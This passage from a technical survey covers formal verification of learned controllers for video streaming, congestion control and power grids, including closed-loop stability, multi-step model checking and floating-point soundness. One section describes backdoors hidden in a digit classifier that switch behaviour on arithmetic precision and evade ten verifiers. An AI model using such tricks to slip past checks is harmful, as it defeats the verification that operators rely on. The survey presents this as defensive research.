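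The proof applies only to the tree, not to the network it copies. Zangooei and colleagues report that Metis, which approximates networking policies with decision trees, matched the original network's decisions only 84% of the time. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree itself and accept any loss in performance.

A readable policy can also be unsafe. König and colleagues trained their trees directly with reinforcement learning instead of copying a network. Before repair, none of their pole-balancing trees with near-maximal reward passed the check for 200 steps, and the check verified one for only 27 steps. A tree also changes its action abruptly at every boundary between leaves with different actions, so it can violate a robustness rule as easily as a network can.

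### Comparing the costs

Counterexample retraining preserves the original design but requires the most verification. Every round needs a check, and an unknown result leaves no counterexample to train on and no proof to end the loop. If all six of Pensieve's queries for one monotonicity rule reached the 600-second limit, a single round would take an hour on one solver. The two-layer CMARS networks are better candidates because Gurobi resolved all their queries.

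Canopy's checks take much less computation, but they run throughout training. Orca trained at 29.6 epochs per second without them and at 6.2 with five parts per check, so training took almost five times as long. Raising λ, the weight given to the rules, from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delays by 42% but also hurt performance by reducing bandwidth use by 10.1%.

Built-in monotonicity requires the least verification but the most confidence in the rule, because training cannot learn an exception. The loss of accuracy can be small. In the regression tests by Fingerhut and colleagues, the constrained networks' R² score (the share of variation that a model explains) was at most 0.011 below that of ordinary networks. Putting too much weight on tight bounds reduced accuracy more, lowering R² from 0.9999 to 0.86 on a model of connected water tanks.

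None of these studies retrained Pensieve, CMARS or Aurora to satisfy the diffRL rules, so it is unknown how much reward those controllers would lose. Aurora would be the simplest to start with, because its single output needs no thresholds and its network is small enough to retrain several times with different random seeds. For a controller that chooses from a list of actions, a monotone score with thresholds is the most promising design if experts are sure of the direction for every feature they constrain. If they are less sure, retraining on counterexamples is safer, because they can inspect each violation before deciding whether to retrain the policy to remove it.

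## From a single decision to behaviour over time

A policy can satisfy every monotonicity and robustness rule and still control a system badly, because each action affects the inputs to later decisions. The rules describe only the policy, but the outcome depends on the whole closed loop, including the environment and how long it takes to respond.

### One policy in two loops

Suppose a sender tries to keep its rate at a target, and the error e is its current rate minus that target. At each step t, the policy changes the rate by −K times the error, where K is a positive constant. If the policy sees the current error, the loop is:

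e(t+1) = e(t) − K·e(t) = (1 − K)·e(t)

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − K. The error dies out if this factor is between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable for K between 0 and 2.

If each measurement arrives one step late, the policy reacts to the previous error instead:

e(t+1) = e(t) − K·e(t−1)

Substituting e(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + K = 0, and the error dies out if both solutions for z have an absolute value below 1. For positive K up to ¼, both solutions are real and lie between 0 and 1. For larger K, they are complex with absolute value √K. The delayed loop is therefore stable only for K between 0 and 1.

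With K = 1.2, the first loop settles and the second diverges. The table shows what happens after the error jumps from 0 to 1:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One step of delay | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 | −1.01 | −2.55 |

In the delayed loop, the policy keeps correcting an error it has already removed. The swings grow by about 10% per step on average.

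Both loops use the same policy. Its action falls steadily as the measured error rises, and a change of 0.01 in the measurement changes the action by only 0.012. A solver would return the same result for both loops, because the delay is not part of the network. If the policy also received its own last action, it could add that action to the delayed measurement to get the current error, and the loop would again be stable for K up to 2.

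### How small errors add up

A robustness rule limits how far noise can move one action, but the environment may amplify the effect afterwards. Suppose noise shifts the state by at most w at each step, and the loop multiplies any existing deviation by a. After T steps, the deviation can be as large as:

w(1 + a + a² + … + aᵀ⁻¹)

With w = 0.01 and a = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.1. After 50 steps, it can reach 0.5 with a = 1 and 11.6 with a = 1.1. Marzari and colleagues likewise warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe because errors compound.

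Errors can also add up in video streaming. Suppose a connection carries 2.5 megabits per second and the player holds 12 seconds of video. A four-second segment at 1850 kilobits per second downloads in about 3 seconds, so the buffer grows. At 2850 kilobits per second, one level higher, the download takes 4.56 seconds, so the buffer shrinks by 0.56 seconds per segment. If Pensieve keeps choosing 2850, playback stalls during the fifteenth download.

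The diffRL robustness rule allows neighbouring inputs to differ by one level, so it does not rule out this mistake. Pensieve could avoid the stall by lowering the bitrate as the buffer drains, but none of the diffRL rules require this.

### What a proof about every input secures

Zangooei and colleagues require their rules to hold at every input in the operational range, so a proof applies regardless of what happened before an input. For example, it covers a nearly empty buffer whether the video has just started or the connection has been slow for a minute. The proof also doesn't rely on a model of the network connection, so it stays valid if the connection behaves unexpectedly.

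The proof guarantees that no two related inputs within the operational range can lead to a forbidden pair of actions. It does not guarantee outcomes, such as whether the buffer runs empty or the sending rate settles. In the delayed loop, the policy satisfies its rules at every step, but the error grows until it leaves the operational range, where the proof no longer applies even to single decisions.

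A monotonicity rule also does not compare one decision with the next. Between two real decisions, Pensieve's buffer level, previous bitrate and history of measurements all change, so the bitrate can drop after throughput rises without breaking the rule.

### Searching through sequences of decisions

Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL, a tool that checks several decisions in a row. Like Verily, it uses bounded model checking, which searches for a violation within a fixed number of states, k. The user specifies the possible starting states, the bad states and a transition relation, which determines which states can follow each other. The tool then joins k copies of the network and passes the result to Marabou. These copies represent successive decisions, whereas the two copies in a diffRL query represent alternatives at the same moment. Ten copies of Aurora's 48-neuron network have up to 2⁴⁸⁰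 activation patterns.

The history in the policy's input, which Eliyahu and colleagues call a history buffer, makes the search easier. The version of Aurora in this study received measurements from ten steps. The next input must repeat nine of them, shifted by one place, so only the newest entry can vary.

For a liveness property, whiRL searches for a cycle of states in which the desired event never happens, since the system could repeat that cycle forever. This does not work for Pensieve, because the number of segments left falls at every step, so no state can recur. For Pensieve, whiRL therefore checks bounded liveness, which requires the desired event to happen within a set number of steps.

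Aurora had mixed results:

| Conditions | Required response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low delay, no loss | Eventually change the rate | No violation for k up to 10 |
| Low delay, no loss | Eventually raise the rate | Violation at k = 2 |
| Low delay, heavy loss | Lower the rate immediately | Violation at k = 1 |
| Low delay, heavy loss | Eventually lower the rate | No violation for k up to 8 |

In the first violation, Aurora kept lowering its rate to the minimum although the connection was excellent. In the second, it left the rate unchanged despite heavy packet loss. But whiRL found no cycle of up to eight states in which Aurora never reduced its rate under such losses, so a wrong decision at one step does not always turn into lasting bad behaviour. The check took seconds for cycles of up to three states and hours for cycles of seven or eight, and it did not finish within 24 hours for cycles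 of nine or more.

For Pensieve, whiRL found a violation at every k from 2 to 8. In the longest violation, a 36-second video played at the lowest bitrate after its first segment, although each segment downloaded faster than it played. The opposite rule, that Pensieve should not keep choosing higher bitrates on a very poor connection, had no violations for the same values of k. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward's heavy penalty for interruptions explains the difference.

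They also checked both controllers during training. Aurora satisfied two of its four rules after the first of seven training episodes but never satisfied the other two.

These checks use a very permissive model of the environment. For Aurora, the transition relation describes how the history shifts but not how the sending rate affects delay or loss, so the newest measurements can take any values that fit the conditions in the rule. A proof therefore holds on every real connection that meets those conditions, but a counterexample may involve a sequence that no real connection would produce. The model also cannot show that a loop is stable, because it allows the next error to be large whatever the policy does.

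### Proofs without a step limit

Even if whiRL finds no violation within k steps, a longer run may contain one. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) introduced whiRL 2.0, which uses k-induction to prove that rules hold for runs of any length.

Suppose Aurora should eventually raise its rate when conditions stay excellent. The tool searches for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, in which conditions are excellent but Aurora never raises its rate. If there are none, every stretch of k decisions under those conditions contains an increase, so the rule always holds. If the solver finds such a sequence, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach the sequence's first state, or Aurora may raise its rate one step later. The tool then increases k and tries again, alternating between this search for a proof and whiRL's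 search for violations.

With k = 2, whiRL 2.0 proved in a few seconds that Aurora eventually raises its rate under excellent conditions. With k = 5, it took about 4.5 hours to prove that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under sustained heavy loss.

The first proof conflicts with whiRL's counterexample for the same rule. The cycle in that counterexample is a sequence in which Aurora never raises its rate, so the two results cannot both be correct for the same network and conditions. Amir and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The two studies may have used different trained networks or slightly different definitions of excellent conditions.

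For Pensieve, whiRL 2.0 proved the rule about poor connections with k = 1. No single decision under the stated conditions broke the rule, so checking single decisions was enough to prove that it holds over time. The conditions were narrow, with the buffer holding exactly four seconds of video and all eight recent downloads taking the same time, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. The formal version of the rule excludes only the highest bitrate.

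The verification tool whiRL 2.0 can simplify a check by letting some inputs take any value. For the job scheduler DeepRM, it let resource use vary freely and proved that when the queue holds five identical jobs, the network always ranks scheduling the second job above waiting. With such a queue, DeepRM therefore always tries to schedule a job, even when no resources are free. Earlier counterexamples had shown only that this could happen. The proof also implies that DeepRM never waits when half the resources are free and five small jobs are queued, but Kazak and colleagues had reported that DeepRM violated this rule. The networks in the two studies may have differed.

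Another way to prove safety for runs of any length is to find an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave. If the set contains every starting state and no bad state, the system is always safe. Finding such a set is difficult, so whiRL 2.0 uses binary search to look for useful limits. One search determined how far Aurora could lower its rate in a single step under excellent conditions. The result limits the size of each cut but not their total, since many small cuts can still take the rate to its minimum.

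The searches also showed that violations occurred under different conditions in several Aurora networks that had earned similar rewards. In some, a violation required the highest recent ratio of packets sent to packets delivered to be at least twice the lowest, while in others only the absolute values of the ratios mattered.

### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis uses a more detailed model of the environment. It starts with a set of possible states and calculates a larger set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains a bad state, the system is safe for that many steps.

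The sets can grow much faster than the real system allows. In the loop without delay, let K be 0.5 and let the error start between −1 and 1. After one step, the error lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A crude method that bounds the error and the correction separately ignores that they always have opposite signs, so it adds a correction of up to 0.5 to an error of up to 1 and gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range is −57.7 to 57.7, while the true range is about −0.001 to 0.001.

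Marzari and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Everett and colleagues that uses linear bounds to track such relationships. In this example, linear bounds would be exact. With a neural network they are only approximate and become looser as the number of steps grows, so the method has to divide the starting set into smaller parts.

A good bound can prove safety for all time. In the example, the range after one step lies inside the starting range, so the error can never leave the starting range.

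For Pensieve, a reachability proof would need an equation for the buffer and a range for future throughput. Throughput has to stay above some minimum in the model, because a connection that stops completely will empty any buffer.

### Policies that choose at random

The methods above assume a deterministic policy. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate an upper limit on the probability that a randomised policy reaches a failure state within k steps.

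The method groups nearby states and uses an optimisation solver to bound each logit within a group. It then uses these bounds to derive a range for the probability of each action. A model of the environment determines which group each action leads to. The probability ranges and the environment model together form an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

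The ranges can make the final answer imprecise. If the chance of failure at each step is between 1% and 3%, the chance over seven steps is between 6.8% and 19.2%, and the method reports the upper figure. To narrow the ranges, it splits groups in which the action probabilities vary too much.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three small control tasks:

- In one task, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. The method proved that failure within 20 steps was impossible from a small set of starting states. For a larger set, describing the groups as rectangles gave a limit of 63% in one test, but using eight-sided shapes reduced it to zero.
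- In a cruise-control task, the limits on the chance of a collision within seven steps ranged from 3.1% to 62%, depending on the shape and size of the groups. The lowest took 152 minutes to calculate.
- For balancing a pendulum, the limit was 5.7% over six steps.

A high limit may therefore result from groups that are too coarse rather than from a dangerous policy. The number of steps was usually the largest the method could handle in three hours.

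The environment model has to give the exact next state for each action, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Bacci and Parker say the method could also include other random events with a finite number of outcomes. The method requires a finite list of actions, so it would be a better fit for a version of Pensieve that samples its bitrate than for Aurora, whose actions are continuous.

### When the whole system is monotone

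Proofs about long-run behaviour become much easier if the environment preserves order as well. A system is monotone if raising any part of its state or any outside disturbance never lowers any part of the next state. In a simple queue, for example, more waiting packets or more arrivals never lead to a shorter queue at the next step.

In such a system, the highest starting state and the largest disturbances produce a trajectory that stays above all others. Suppose the unsafe set is upper-closed, meaning that raising any part of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Then if the highest trajectory is safe, all the others are too.

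A simulation covers only finitely many steps, so a proof that a system stays safe forever uses a barrier certificate. This is a function B that is below a threshold at every starting state and above it at every unsafe state, where the system can never move from below the threshold to above it. Consider a queue that evolves as q(t+1) = 0.5q(t) + u, where u is between 0 and 1. The queue starts at 1 or below and is unsafe at 3 or above. Let B(q) = q and set the threshold to 2. From any q up to 2, the next value is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so the queue never exceeds the threshold. Checking only the highest values of q and u is enough because the system is monotone.

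In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) proved that a monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set is safe under all permitted disturbances exactly when a monotone barrier certificate exists. They trained a neural network as the certificate, using a structure that guarantees it is monotone.

The certificate is checked by dividing the state space into boxes and examining two corners of each. In each box where B is below the threshold at the lowest corner, B must also be below it one step after the highest corner, under the largest disturbance. This covers the whole box because if B is below the threshold at any state in the box, it is also below it at the lowest corner, and no state in the box can lead to a higher value of B than the highest corner does. Some certificates use several steps instead of one, which can reduce the number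 of boxes.

The method certified a road-traffic model with 1,000 state variables in about nine minutes and a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables in about 13 minutes. Two competing methods failed on both, one because it did not converge and the other because it ran out of memory. The number of simulator queries grows in proportion to the number of variables, as long as the number of boxes does not grow with it. But even a traffic example with only two variables needed 103,000 boxes when the certificate used a one-step lookahead.

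The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and return the correct next one, but it does not need equations for the environment. The user must also know that the system is monotone. If training fails to produce a certificate, it remains unknown whether the system is safe.

A monotone policy does not guarantee a monotone system. In the loop without delay, the next error is (1 − K)e, which preserves order only if K is at most 1. At K = 1.2 the loop is stable, but a higher error leads to a lower one at the next step. The delayed loop does not preserve order for any positive K, because a higher previous error reduces the next one. A congestion controller that cuts its rate when delays rise can break the order in the same way.

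Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but this can discard the feature that makes a loop stable. A standard embedding tracks an upper and a lower bound on the error. The delayed loop with K = 0.5 is stable, but these bounds grow by about 37% per step, so they prove nothing about its long-run behaviour.

### Voltage and frequency control

In power grids, a monotone policy can guarantee stability directly. The frequency of a grid rises when generators supply more power than users consume and falls when they supply less. Let ω be the deviation from the normal frequency and u(ω) the amount by which a controller reduces the power supply. For a single generator, a simple model is:

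M·dω/dt = −D·ω − u(ω)

The positive constants M and D represent inertia and natural damping. If u is increasing and u(0) = 0, then u has the same sign as ω and pushes the frequency back towards normal. The quantity V = ½Mω² changes at the rate −Dω² − ω·u(ω), which is negative whenever ω is not zero. V therefore keeps falling until the deviation disappears, which makes it a Lyapunov function.

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) applies this approach to power systems. If every controller is an increasing function that passes through the origin, the system returns to its operating point from a large set of disturbed states. The controllers are ReLU networks built to satisfy this condition. In simulations they outperformed the usual linear controllers, while reinforcement learning without the condition could produce unstable controllers. *Stable Reinforcement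 Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) imposes the same condition on controllers that respond to an accumulated signal.

Both parts of the condition matter. The function u(ω) = ω + 1 is increasing but does not pass through the origin, so in the simple model the frequency settles at −1/(D + 1) instead of zero. A monotonicity rule with a tolerance is not enough either, because it may let the controller push in the wrong direction near the normal frequency.

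In the simple model, u can be arbitrarily steep because the controller responds continuously and without delay. A controller that acts in steps needs a limit on the slope of u, just as K has to stay below 2 in the loop without delay. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) uses Lipschitz constraints to limit the slope of controllers that regulate voltage. The constrained controllers performed well in simulation, whereas training without the constraints produced a controller that caused very large voltage swings.

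These voltage controllers act separately. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) considers controllers that can exchange information. They can satisfy a less restrictive condition on their combined response, called collective monotonicity, instead of each being monotone.

The stability results rely on physical equations for how a grid responds to each controller. A similar proof for Aurora would need equations for the queue on the link, the delay before Aurora's actions affect its inputs, and the behaviour of other senders on the link.

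## From the verified model to the deployed program

A proof applies to one set of weights, one rule for turning the network's outputs into actions and one range of inputs, and it usually assumes exact arithmetic. The program that controls a real connection can differ from the verified model in any of these ways. A bug in the solver could also make the proof wrong for the model itself.

### Substituted networks and sampled actions

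The diffRL study, like the earlier work by Eliyahu and colleagues, checked a retrained ReLU version of Aurora instead of the original, which uses hyperbolic tangent activations. The two versions earn similar rewards but may make different decisions, as Amir and colleagues' comparison of Aurora networks showed. Eliyahu and colleagues warn that their negative results concern variants of the published systems, and the same is true of their proofs.

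The simplest remedy is to deploy the ReLU network that the solver checked. Another is to verify the original network, since Alpha-Beta-CROWN can now handle hyperbolic tangents, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Pensieve's inputs also differ between studies. Zangooei and colleagues assume that every video is available at all six bitrates, so their proofs don't cover a video without a 1440p version. In the version that Eliyahu and colleagues checked, the same six inputs give the size of the next segment at each bitrate, and these sizes vary during a video. A proof for one version therefore does not apply to the other.

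The deployed program may also choose actions by a different rule than the verified model. Pensieve and DeepRM originally output probabilities, and Eliyahu and colleagues trained variants that always take the most likely action. If the deployed program samples instead, a proof about the most likely action guarantees much less. Suppose Pensieve's logits are always 1 for 4300 kilobits per second, 0.5 for 300 and 0 for the other four bitrates. The deterministic policy always chooses 4300, so it satisfies every monotonicity and robustness property. With sampling, the probabilities are 32% for 4300 and 20% for 300, so the program has a 6.4% chance of choosing 4300 and then 300 in two consecutive decisions, even if the input stays the same.

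An engineer can remove this difference by using the argmax in the deployed program, or the mean in Aurora's case. But Eliyahu and colleagues note that randomness can keep an imperfect policy from getting stuck, so the deterministic version needs its own performance tests.

### Updated weights

Further training can make safe queries unsafe, so a proof holds only for the weights that were verified. One safeguard is to store a cryptographic hash of the weights (a short fingerprint of the file) with the proof and have the program reject any network with a different hash.

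Each new version then needs a new check. Pensieve's three rules require 24 queries, which take at most 4 hours on one solver with the 600-second limit. For CMARS with 30 levels, the three rules require 420 queries, which take up to 70 hours. Running the queries in parallel would shorten the wait.

A property proved with some margin can still hold after a small update to the network. Suppose a solver shows that Aurora's mean cannot fall from 0.20 or more to −0.20 or less between two related inputs. If an update changes the mean by at most 0.05 at every input, the new mean cannot fall from 0.25 or more to −0.25 or less, so the new network still satisfies the original rule. The engineer only has to bound the difference between the old and new networks' outputs on the same input. VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries, previously could not express comparisons between networks.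 Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, can include several networks in one query.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model neural networks with exact real numbers, but the networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. This format cannot represent odd numbers above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, so, evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

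Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to break the guarantees of MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on Gurobi. They took images that the verifier had declared robust and dimmed each one almost to the point where the verifier would no longer declare it robust. They used the verifier to find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the network's answer, then added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels until rounding errors changed the answer.

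The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 images and five ways of computing the same network. One fast convolution method accounted for 32 of the 82 successes, although only a fifth of the cases used it.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did not wrongly certify any of the dimmed images because its looser bounds could not prove any of them robust. Jia and Rinard therefore built a network specifically to produce a false certification. In exact arithmetic, one of the network's outputs is always zero for the permitted inputs and the other is always 0.0000001, so a rounding error slightly larger than that changes the network's answer. CROWN certified the network as robust, but the attack worked on all five implementations.

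Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One backdoor detects whether the network is running in 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic by calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit and 1 in 64-bit. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

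Other backdoors detect the order of addition. If a computer adds 512 ones, then adds a suitably large number, and then subtracts that number, it gets 512. If it starts with the large number, rounding removes each 1 in turn, and the result after the subtraction is 0. With one of these backdoors, accuracy on the same graphics processor and software rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the program processed ten images at a time instead of one.

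Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, including several based on CROWN. All ten missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order backdoors, although this order backdoor never activated in the eight environments tested. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program could produce.

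These backdoors matter most to an operator that accepts someone else's network because it comes with a proof. In a network without a backdoor, rounding changes a decision only when two logits are almost equal. But if a solver ruled out a forbidden pair of actions by a very small margin, rounding could make that pair possible.

#### Allowing for the error

Calculating a margin that covers rounding is practical for small controllers. By a standard result in numerical analysis, adding n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, produces an error of at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. A CMARS neuron adds 32 products and a constant. Its error, including the rounding of the products, is at most about 0.000002 times the sum of the absolute values of those terms, or 0.00002 if that sum is 10. The calculation also has to include errors passed on from earlier layers.

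Suppose this shows that every logit is accurate to within e. The program can then choose an action only if its exact logit is within 2e of the highest. An engineer can relax each inequality in a query by 2e, so that action a counts as a possible winner when:

Lₐ(x) ≥ Lₖ(x) − 2e for every action k

If the solver still finds no solution, rounding in the deployed network cannot cause a violation, provided the solver's own arithmetic is reliable. The method also guards against the backdoors. For the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the error bound is about 4, larger than the exact value of 1, so the resulting margin would be too large for the check to certify the network.

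The margin has to come from a calculation like this one. Jia and Rinard warn against choosing it informally, such as by proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because the error of an unsound verifier has no known limit.

As another remedy, they suggest restricting weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough, the program can round away every error and obtain the exact result. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation is also reliable if the deployed program always adds numbers in the same known order and the verifier uses the same order and rounding rules. This is easier to arrange for a controller with a few thousand weights on one processor than for a large network on a graphics card.

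A verifier can also analyse the program code instead of the abstract network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that ONNX, the usual format for exchanging networks, leaves out the details this requires, so researchers typically write the network as a C program and verify that. But modelling rounding exactly may make verification harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) places the verification problem in PSPACE for floating-point formats with a fixed exponent width. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe it is larger than NP.

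### Bugs in the verifier

In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query on one set of image classifiers. No other tool had found a counterexample to contradict these results, but they later turned out to be unsound.

For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built verification queries with known answers. They trained 26 networks to give wrong outputs at 206 chosen inputs but correct outputs at nearly all other nearby inputs. Standard searches for counterexamples could not find the chosen inputs, so a verifier had to attempt a proof, and any proof it reported for these queries was false.

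Three of the four verifiers tested produced false proofs. Alpha-Beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so on some networks with average pooling, which replaces groups of neighbouring values with their average. They shared a software library that was written as if the groups never overlap, and its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for every query on one network with hyperbolic tangents and for at least 90% of the queries on two transformer networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how Marabou works with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

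No tool gave a false proof for ordinary ReLU networks without pooling. Four of these networks were fully connected, like CMARS, and contained 31 hidden counterexamples. This is encouraging for controllers, but the queries covered the region around one fixed input, whereas the diffRL queries compare two decisions. Hiding known violations in pairs of inputs would be a useful test of the extended Alpha-Beta-CROWN from the diffRL study.

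The annual competition now includes SoundnessBench and 100 logic puzzles with known answers. The organisers encode the puzzles as ReLU networks in much the same way as in the NP-completeness proof. A verifier loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one.

The 2026 competition also became stricter about counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted inputs that met the query's conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a rule while another reported a violation, and both could be marked correct. The input must now meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers recompute the output in a fixed software environment.

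#### Proofs that another program can check

A "safe" verdict is harder to confirm than a counterexample because there is no single input to test. One solution is for the solver to output a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Suppose a query requires x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.7 and y ≥ 0.5. Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 1.2, which contradicts the first. By Farkas' lemma, any set of linear inequalities without a solution has a weighted sum that produces a contradiction like this. For a ReLU network, the certificate lists the cases that the solver considered and the weights that rule out each one. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are correct.

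*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates to Marabou and examined 113 queries that the verifier had declared safe. Some certificates were wrong, probably because of rounding, but all the verdicts were right. The certificates also don't cover Marabou's preprocessing step, so a bug there could go unnoticed.

Marabou's own checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a separate checker that uses exact arithmetic and has a formally verified core. The checker confirmed Marabou's proofs for 90 queries about a navigation robot. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls for extending this kind of checking to other solvers.

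For now, agreement between different solvers is a partial substitute for a checked certificate. A bug in one solver would not undermine the proofs for Aurora, which all three solvers found. But most of the capacity-utilisation answers for the larger Pensieve network came from a single solver. Even a checked certificate covers only the network computed in exact arithmetic, so the engineer still has to allow for rounding in the deployed program.

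### Inputs outside the proved range

A program can easily check whether every feature lies within the range that the proof covers. If any feature falls outside it, the program can use a simple fallback instead of the network, such as a rule that sets the bitrate according to the buffer level.

This does not guarantee that the combined controller satisfies the same rules. Suppose the proof for Pensieve covers only states with at least 6 seconds of buffered video. The network might choose 2850 kilobits per second at 6.1 seconds, while the fallback chooses 300 at 5.9 seconds. The bitrate then changes by four levels between two nearly identical inputs, even though the network and the fallback may each be robust on their own. To prevent this, the engineer also has to check the switch between them. If the fallback always chooses 300 just below 6 seconds, the network must choose at most 1200, two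 levels higher, just above it. This is a region property, so the check needs only one copy of the network.

Another option is to move every out-of-range value to the nearest permitted value before it reaches the network. This never increases the difference between two readings or reverses their order, so a monotonicity or robustness proof for a box of inputs extends to every possible input. But the decision may be bad. With 1 second of video left, the network would act as if it had 6 seconds and might choose a segment that takes 5 seconds to download.

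The fallback may also be in control most of the time. For example, if Aurora's proofs don't cover cases where nearly all sent packets are acknowledged, the fallback would handle every healthy connection.

Marzari and colleagues describe a more ambitious approach called shielding, in which a runtime monitor changes or rejects unsafe actions. Shielding can guarantee safety over long periods, but researchers have demonstrated it mainly on small, finite-state problems. If the monitor relies on a learned safety function, that function needs verification too. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest adding any hand-written override rules to whiRL's model of the system, so that the solver checks the network and the rules together.

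A range check can miss noise larger than ε because a wrong reading may still look normal. A robustness proof limits how far errors of up to 2ε can move the bitrate, but beyond that the changes it allows can add up to Pensieve's whole bitrate range. The program could also limit how far the bitrate changes from one segment to the next. A limit of two levels would prevent larger jumps however large the noise, but Pensieve would then need three segments to drop from 4300 to 300 when a connection really fails.

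### Trials with real viewers

A program that matches the verified model exactly can still perform worse in use than it did in simulation. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested this for video streaming in *Learning in situ*. Their website, Puffer, streamed live television and randomly assigned each session to one of several bitrate algorithms, without telling viewers which one they had. In about a year, it streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users.

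The learned and more sophisticated algorithms did well in simulators but struggled to beat a simple rule based on the buffer level. In the main comparison, video stalled 0.17% of the time with Pensieve and 0.19% with the simple rule. But Pensieve's average picture quality was lower, at 16.26 decibels compared with 16.56 on a standard measure of similarity to the original video.

The team's own algorithm, Fugu, did better, with stalls 0.13% of the time and an average quality of 16.64 decibels. Fugu uses a neural network only to predict download times and leaves the choice of bitrate to a conventional algorithm. The team retrained the network every day on data from real viewers. A version trained in an emulator performed much worse on the live site. Daily retraining makes verification difficult, because each new network would need a new proof within a day.

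Facebook had more success with a learned bitrate policy. In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) report a week-long worldwide trial with more than 30 million viewing sessions. The learned policy performed slightly better than Facebook's existing algorithm, raising the average bitrate by 1.6% and reducing stalls by 0.4%.

For deployment, Facebook replaced the trained neural network with a linear approximation that was easier to run and understand. A proof about the original network would not have covered this approximation. However, linear policies can be easy to verify. If each bitrate's score is a linear function of throughput, and higher bitrates have larger coefficients, the chosen bitrate never falls as throughput rises. An engineer can confirm this by comparing a few coefficients, without a solver.

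Neither trial used formal verification. Eliyahu et al. and Zangooei et al. checked research networks but did not deploy them, so their results do not show how a verified controller performs for real users.
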